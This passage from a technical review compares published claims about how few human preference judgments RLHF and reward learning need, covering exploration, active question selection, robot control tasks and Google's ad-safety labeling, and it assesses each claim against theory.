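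Aouad and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, because they varied the number of comparisons. Reward kept rising as they added comparisons, but slowly. If their formula holds far beyond the range they tested, going from 200,000 comparisons to a billion would add about as much reward as going from 600 to 300,000. A thousandfold saving in judgments can therefore correspond to a fairly modest improvement in the replies.

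A saving measured on a small model may also shrink on a larger one. Hou and colleagues found that, with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter policy.

### Other tests of exploration

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on exploration, which used a narrower range of prompts, reported two- to fivefold savings. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), by some of the same researchers, also used an ensemble-like model of uncertainty and reported good performance with far fewer queries. That study trained only the reward model on the answers, so the benefit didn't depend on improving the language model, which stayed fixed.

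*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compares its method with others that also collect judgments online, which is a harder test. Its algorithm asks the judge only about prompts on which an ensemble disagrees about the best reply, and labels the rest with its own predictions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test whose judge played no part in training, Llama-3-8B scored 40.6 after about 6,600 judgments with this algorithm, 40.6 after 9,300 with an earlier exploration method, SEA, and 40.5 after 38,400 with ordinary online training.

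These figures suggest a four- to sixfold saving beyond that from online collection, though each comes from a single run. Part of the saving comes from the model labeling its own data. Choosing which prompts to send to the judge also mattered. In a test on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, sending the same share at random gave lower win rates. The three exploration methods' final AlpacaEval scores on that model were too close to rank, but Singhal and colleagues' method used 27,300 judgments, while the others used 45,300 and 64,000. Their simulated training judge was perfectly consistent, so these results may also be too favorable.

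*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from choosing questions. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared random selection with a method that first picks prompts on which the model's replies are unpredictable, then takes the pairs of replies with the largest predicted reward gap. The method rarely did better than random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long.

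This is weaker evidence against Asghari and colleagues' claim than it might seem. The method favors lopsided pairs, whose answers tend to be predictable and uninformative, while the exploring algorithm in the DeepMind study looks for pairs on which its estimates disagree.

Another finding by Oh and colleagues raises more concern about the DeepMind result. When a weak reward model was the judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points. Asghari and colleagues report win rates from a much stronger judge, but no separate test of the model's abilities.

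As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the researchers' experiment. The researchers say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce it, and both the prompts and the judge are internal to Google. A reviewer for the newsletter The Weekly Salt, in *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, thinks the measured saving seems solid within the simulator but doubts that the same curve would hold for real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

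Testing the projection with a public reward model as the judge would be much cheaper than collecting a billion judgments. If the ratio of exponents is 2.18, about 58,000 judgments with exploration should match 2 million offline. If the saving stays at tenfold, it would take 200,000 judgments to match them. Running plain online RLHF as well would show how much of any difference comes from exploration.

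## Checking claims from robotics and from selecting fewer labels

Theory is easier to compare with experiment for simulated robots than for language models. A robot's reward often depends on a few measurements, such as height and speed, and a program can score the result using the true reward.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons of short clips and less than an hour of human time. Teaching another robot to run on one leg took 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what behavior they wanted and how the method worked.

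The number of answers needed depends on what counts as a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) reports giving the same method 350 human answers. The goal was to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and the robot did one. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports repeated double backflips from 300 human answers. Its reward model could take into account what had happened earlier, such as how many times the robot had already turned. A model that scored each moment separately failed to learn the behavior, so what the reward model could represent mattered more here than the number of answers.

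Christiano and colleagues also tried eight robot tasks with known rewards. With 700 comparisons, their method nearly matched training on the true reward.

A rough bound gives a similar number. The true rewards in these tasks are quadratic functions of the robot's measurements. With ten measurements, such a function has 65 weights: ten for the measurements, ten for their squares and 45 for their products. The d/ε rule, which assumes random questions and consistent answers, gives 650 comparisons for d = 65 and an error rate ε of 10%. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and the learner was a neural network with no built-in assumption that the reward was quadratic. Still, 700 comparisons is about what an ordinary method should need.

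In some of these tests, a program answered instead of people and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On the Atari games, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 from the program. A count based on simulated answers could therefore easily be half the number people would need to give, though each human result comes from a single run.

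Christiano and colleagues also report reducing the need for human feedback about a thousandfold, the same factor that Asghari and colleagues project for language models. The two claims use different baselines. The robotics figure is relative to having a person score all of the system's experience. In 2017, 5,000 judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25, so Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from cutting the number of judgments further.

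In some tasks, their rule of asking where the reward models disagreed most worked worse than asking about random pairs.

### Recent work on control tasks

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, measured the benefit of choosing questions on 12 control tasks. Each learner started with eight comparisons and then asked 60 more, either at random or by picking the question with the highest expected information. A program answered, with Bradley–Terry errors on 5% to 15% of the questions. The learners differed in how they estimated their own uncertainty:

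| Method of estimating uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks (an ensemble) | 0.12 | Yes |
| A bell-curve approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | Yes |
| Random sampling of the network's last layer | 0.03 | Yes |
| The researchers' own method, which tracks 200 combinations of weights | 0.01 | No |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | −0.02 | No |

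The gain is the difference in how well the learner predicted new answers, averaged over the whole run. With chosen questions, the researchers' method beat the ensemble by 0.05. Their method therefore probably did better with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones, which suggests that a better way of learning from the answers improved predictions more than better questions did.

The rule for choosing pairs also mattered. The two strongest methods did no better than with random questions when they selected the pairs that caused the most disagreement or those with the least predictable answers. Better predictions also didn't lead to clearly better behavior. Policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

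At a 10% error rate, 68 answers carry at most 36 bits, which is less than a fifth of a bit for each of the 200 combinations of weights. The answers can't have determined the whole network, so the tasks must be simple enough for a rough estimate to predict well. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from many crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted those answers well.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates wrong answers. It samples 16 reward networks that fit the answers so far, and selects a pair of clips for human comparison only if at least five of the networks rank the pair differently from the rest. After every ten answers, it rules out the networks that contradict too many of them. For example, if two answers in ten may be wrong, it keeps only networks that match at least eight.

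A program answered 300 to 1,000 comparisons per task when every answer was right and 400 to 1,500 when 20% were wrong. On a walking task, training on the true reward scored 473. With perfect answers, the new method scored 459 and a standard Bradley–Terry learner scored 444. With 30% of answers wrong, they scored 417 and 277. Both learners chose their questions by disagreement, so the comparison shows the value of tolerating errors but gives little evidence about how to choose questions. The new method also had the advantage of being given the true error rate. It did much worse when it was set to assume no errors and 20% of answers were wrong.

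Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound for consistent answers. Leaving out a smaller term, it is of order:

ζ × d log ζ × log(1/ε)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers the networks can produce, and ζ measures how slowly disagreement shrinks as the candidates improve. Their networks have more than 130,000 weights, and d is usually at least about that large. With ζ = 2 and ε = 10%, the formula gives about 400,000 answers, compared with the 800 they used for walking. The bound is far too loose to explain the result. A more likely reason is that the true reward for walking depends only on the robot's height, tilt and forward speed.

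The effect of errors also suggests that the learner had more answers than it needed. If exactly two answers in ten are wrong, the wrong two could be any of 45 pairs, so ten answers carry at most about 4.5 bits instead of 10. A learner already near the minimum would need at least 2.2 times as many answers as it would without errors. On the walking task and a pole-balancing task, Xie and colleagues used about 1.5 times as many, and scores fell by about 5% or less.

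### Fewer answers or less time

A method can also save answers by asking for more in each one. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared three kinds of question for teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. They simulated the answers from crowd workers' ratings, and ran a separate study to measure how long people take:

| Question | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total time |
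|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive (or negative) of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking takes about a seventh as many answers as labeling, but still takes more than half as much time. Christiano and colleagues found a similar trade-off with video, where comparing longer clips taught the system more per answer but less per frame.

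### Google's ad-safety labels

The largest published saving in this area comes from a classification task, in which a model judges whether an ad breaks a rule, such as a ban on clickbait. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google chose the ads for experts to label:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads, working from a written description of the rule.
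2. A program groups similar ads within each label, and looks for places where a group of "clickbait" ads overlaps a group of "benign" ones.
3. From each overlap, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts.
4. Some of the experts' labels go into training the model and the rest into testing it. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. The curated training sets had about 400 to 450 examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one.

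| Model size and task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with curated expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | .24 | .25 |
| 1.8 billion, harder task | .13 | .13 |
| 3.25 billion, easier task | .36 | .56 |
| 3.25 billion, harder task | .23 | .38 |

If the model and the experts each flag 40% of ads, a rise in kappa from .36 to .56 means they agree on 79% of ads instead of 69%. The smaller model matched its baseline with a few hundred examples, but the baseline's kappa was only .13, so matching it proves little. Even the larger model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did; the crowd workers' kappas were .59 and .41.

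The curated examples differed from the crowd's in three ways at once:

- **Selection.** The program looked for confusing cases.
- **Label quality.** Experts agreed with one another at a kappa of about .8. Krause and Chang say that labels have to be at least this reliable to beat crowd labels consistently.
- **Class balance.** About 40% of the curated examples broke the rule, compared with about 5% of the crowd's.

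The experiment didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen ads labeled by experts, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Theory predicts that searching for rare cases greatly reduces the number of labels needed. The 250 examples for the harder task included about 100 rule-breaking ads. Finding 100 at random would take about 2,000 labels if 5% of ads break the rule, and more than 10,000 at the rate of under 1% in Google's real traffic. Searching for rare cases could therefore account for an eightfold to fortyfold reduction on its own, if rule-breaking examples are what the model lacks.

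The number of human judgments fell by a smaller factor than the number of training examples, because a pair of experts rated each example and testing the models took another 150 to 250 examples. The experts gave about 800 judgments in total for the harder task and 1,300 for the easier one, roughly 75 to 125 times fewer than the crowd gave, though each expert judgment presumably cost more.

The test sets were also small. With 150 examples, the margin of error on a kappa of .38 is about .15, which is as large as the reported improvement on the harder task. Since experts labeled only confusing ads, the scores don't show how well the models handle ordinary ones.

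The ten-thousandfold figure in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no experimental details. The result is also weak evidence about training an assistant, because deciding whether an ad breaks a rule is much simpler than choosing among all the replies a language model could write.

### New judgments and judgments already collected

Some methods reduce the number of judgments people have to give, while others only reduce the number a model trains on. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce how many judgments people give when training language models, by changing which replies they compare. Ordinary online training draws both replies from the current model. PILAF sometimes draws one from a version pushed further in the direction training has already taken, and the other from a version moved partway back toward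 the original model. *PILAF* proves that, to a first approximation, training on such pairs moves the model in the direction that most increases the person's true reward.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model gave the judgments. The method reduced the labeling and computation needed by over 40% when the researchers collected new comparisons after each full round of training. At a 40% reduction, each judgment replaces about 1.7 ordinary ones. An improvement of that size is theoretically possible even when answers are noisy.

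*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead selects from comparisons that already have labels. Training on 10% of the public UltraFeedback dataset gave better results than training on all of it. But the method drops pairs on which the label and the reward estimates disagree, so it needs all the labels first. It also uses an outside reward model, which had its own training data. The method reduces computing time and can improve the result, but it doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

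Their comparison of selection rules is still useful, because several did worse than random choice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with GPT-4 as the final judge:

| How the 2,000 pairs were chosen | Win rate on summaries | On dialogue | On general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 47% | 84% | 83% |
| Near-ties, according to the outside reward model | 42% | 77% | 73% |
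| Largest gaps, according to the outside reward model | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| Largest gaps, according to a small model trained on 2,000 comparisons | 31% | 92% | 90% |
| Largest gaps, combining both estimates | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| No selection (all the data) | 37% | 92% | 81% |

Near-ties did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, although they are often the most informative questions for a learner that doesn't know the reward. Deng and colleagues start with a good estimate of the reward, so their method is more like a teacher picking clear examples than a learner asking questions. If the estimate is poor, the examples can be poor too. The pairs with the largest gaps under the small model worked well on dialogue but did much worse than random pairs on summaries.

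### When random selection does as well

Oh and colleagues found that their active method rarely beat random selection. They suggest that a modern model's replies already provide varied and useful comparisons, so a selection rule can add little. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, their method did worse than random selection on Qwen3-1.7B.

Active selection did help in one unstable case. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful replies, random selection lowered its average score on standard tests by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, while active selection hardly changed the scores. The random runs varied greatly, which suggests that a few collapsed and lowered the average. In the same harmlessness tests, with GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection preserved the models' abilities better, but random selection won more comparisons.

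Noise is another reason to expect small differences. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes its own active method, predicts that different active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, with AI systems as judges, so a different rule might still do better.

### The claims compared

| Claim | What the researchers counted | Who answered | Does theory predict a gain of this size? |
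|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: backflips from 900 comparisons | New comparisons | The researchers | The number is plausible if few features matter |
| Christiano and colleagues: about a thousandfold less human feedback | Comparisons, against scoring all experience | People and a program | Yes, because a reward model does most of the scoring |
| Zhou and Biyik: better predictions from chosen questions | Prediction quality over 60 new comparisons | A program | Yes, modest gains that depend on the learner |
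| Xie and colleagues: good control from 300 to 1,000 comparisons | New comparisons | A program | Their bound is far too loose to say |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues: 191 answers instead of 1,310 | Answers, with time measured separately | A program based on human ratings | Yes, because each answer carries more information |
| Krause and Chang: 250 to 450 examples instead of 100,000 | Training examples | Experts, against crowd workers | Partly, from finding rare cases and using cleaner labels |
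| Krause and Chang: up to ten-thousandfold in production | Training data | Not stated for production | Too little detail to say |
| Feng and colleagues: over 40% lower cost | New comparisons and computing | A reward model | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues: better results from 10% of the data | Comparisons that already had labels | Existing labels and a reward model | Bounds on new judgments don't apply |
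| Ji and colleagues: about half the labels | Labels used in training | Existing labels, possibly from AI | Yes, but the gain seems to come from the model's own predictions |
| Oh and colleagues: little or no gain over random selection | Comparisons, at equal budgets | AI judges | Yes, since the method favors predictable answers |
| Asghari and colleagues: tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected | New comparisons | A reward model | Tenfold is possible, but a thousandfold requires the advantage to keep growing |
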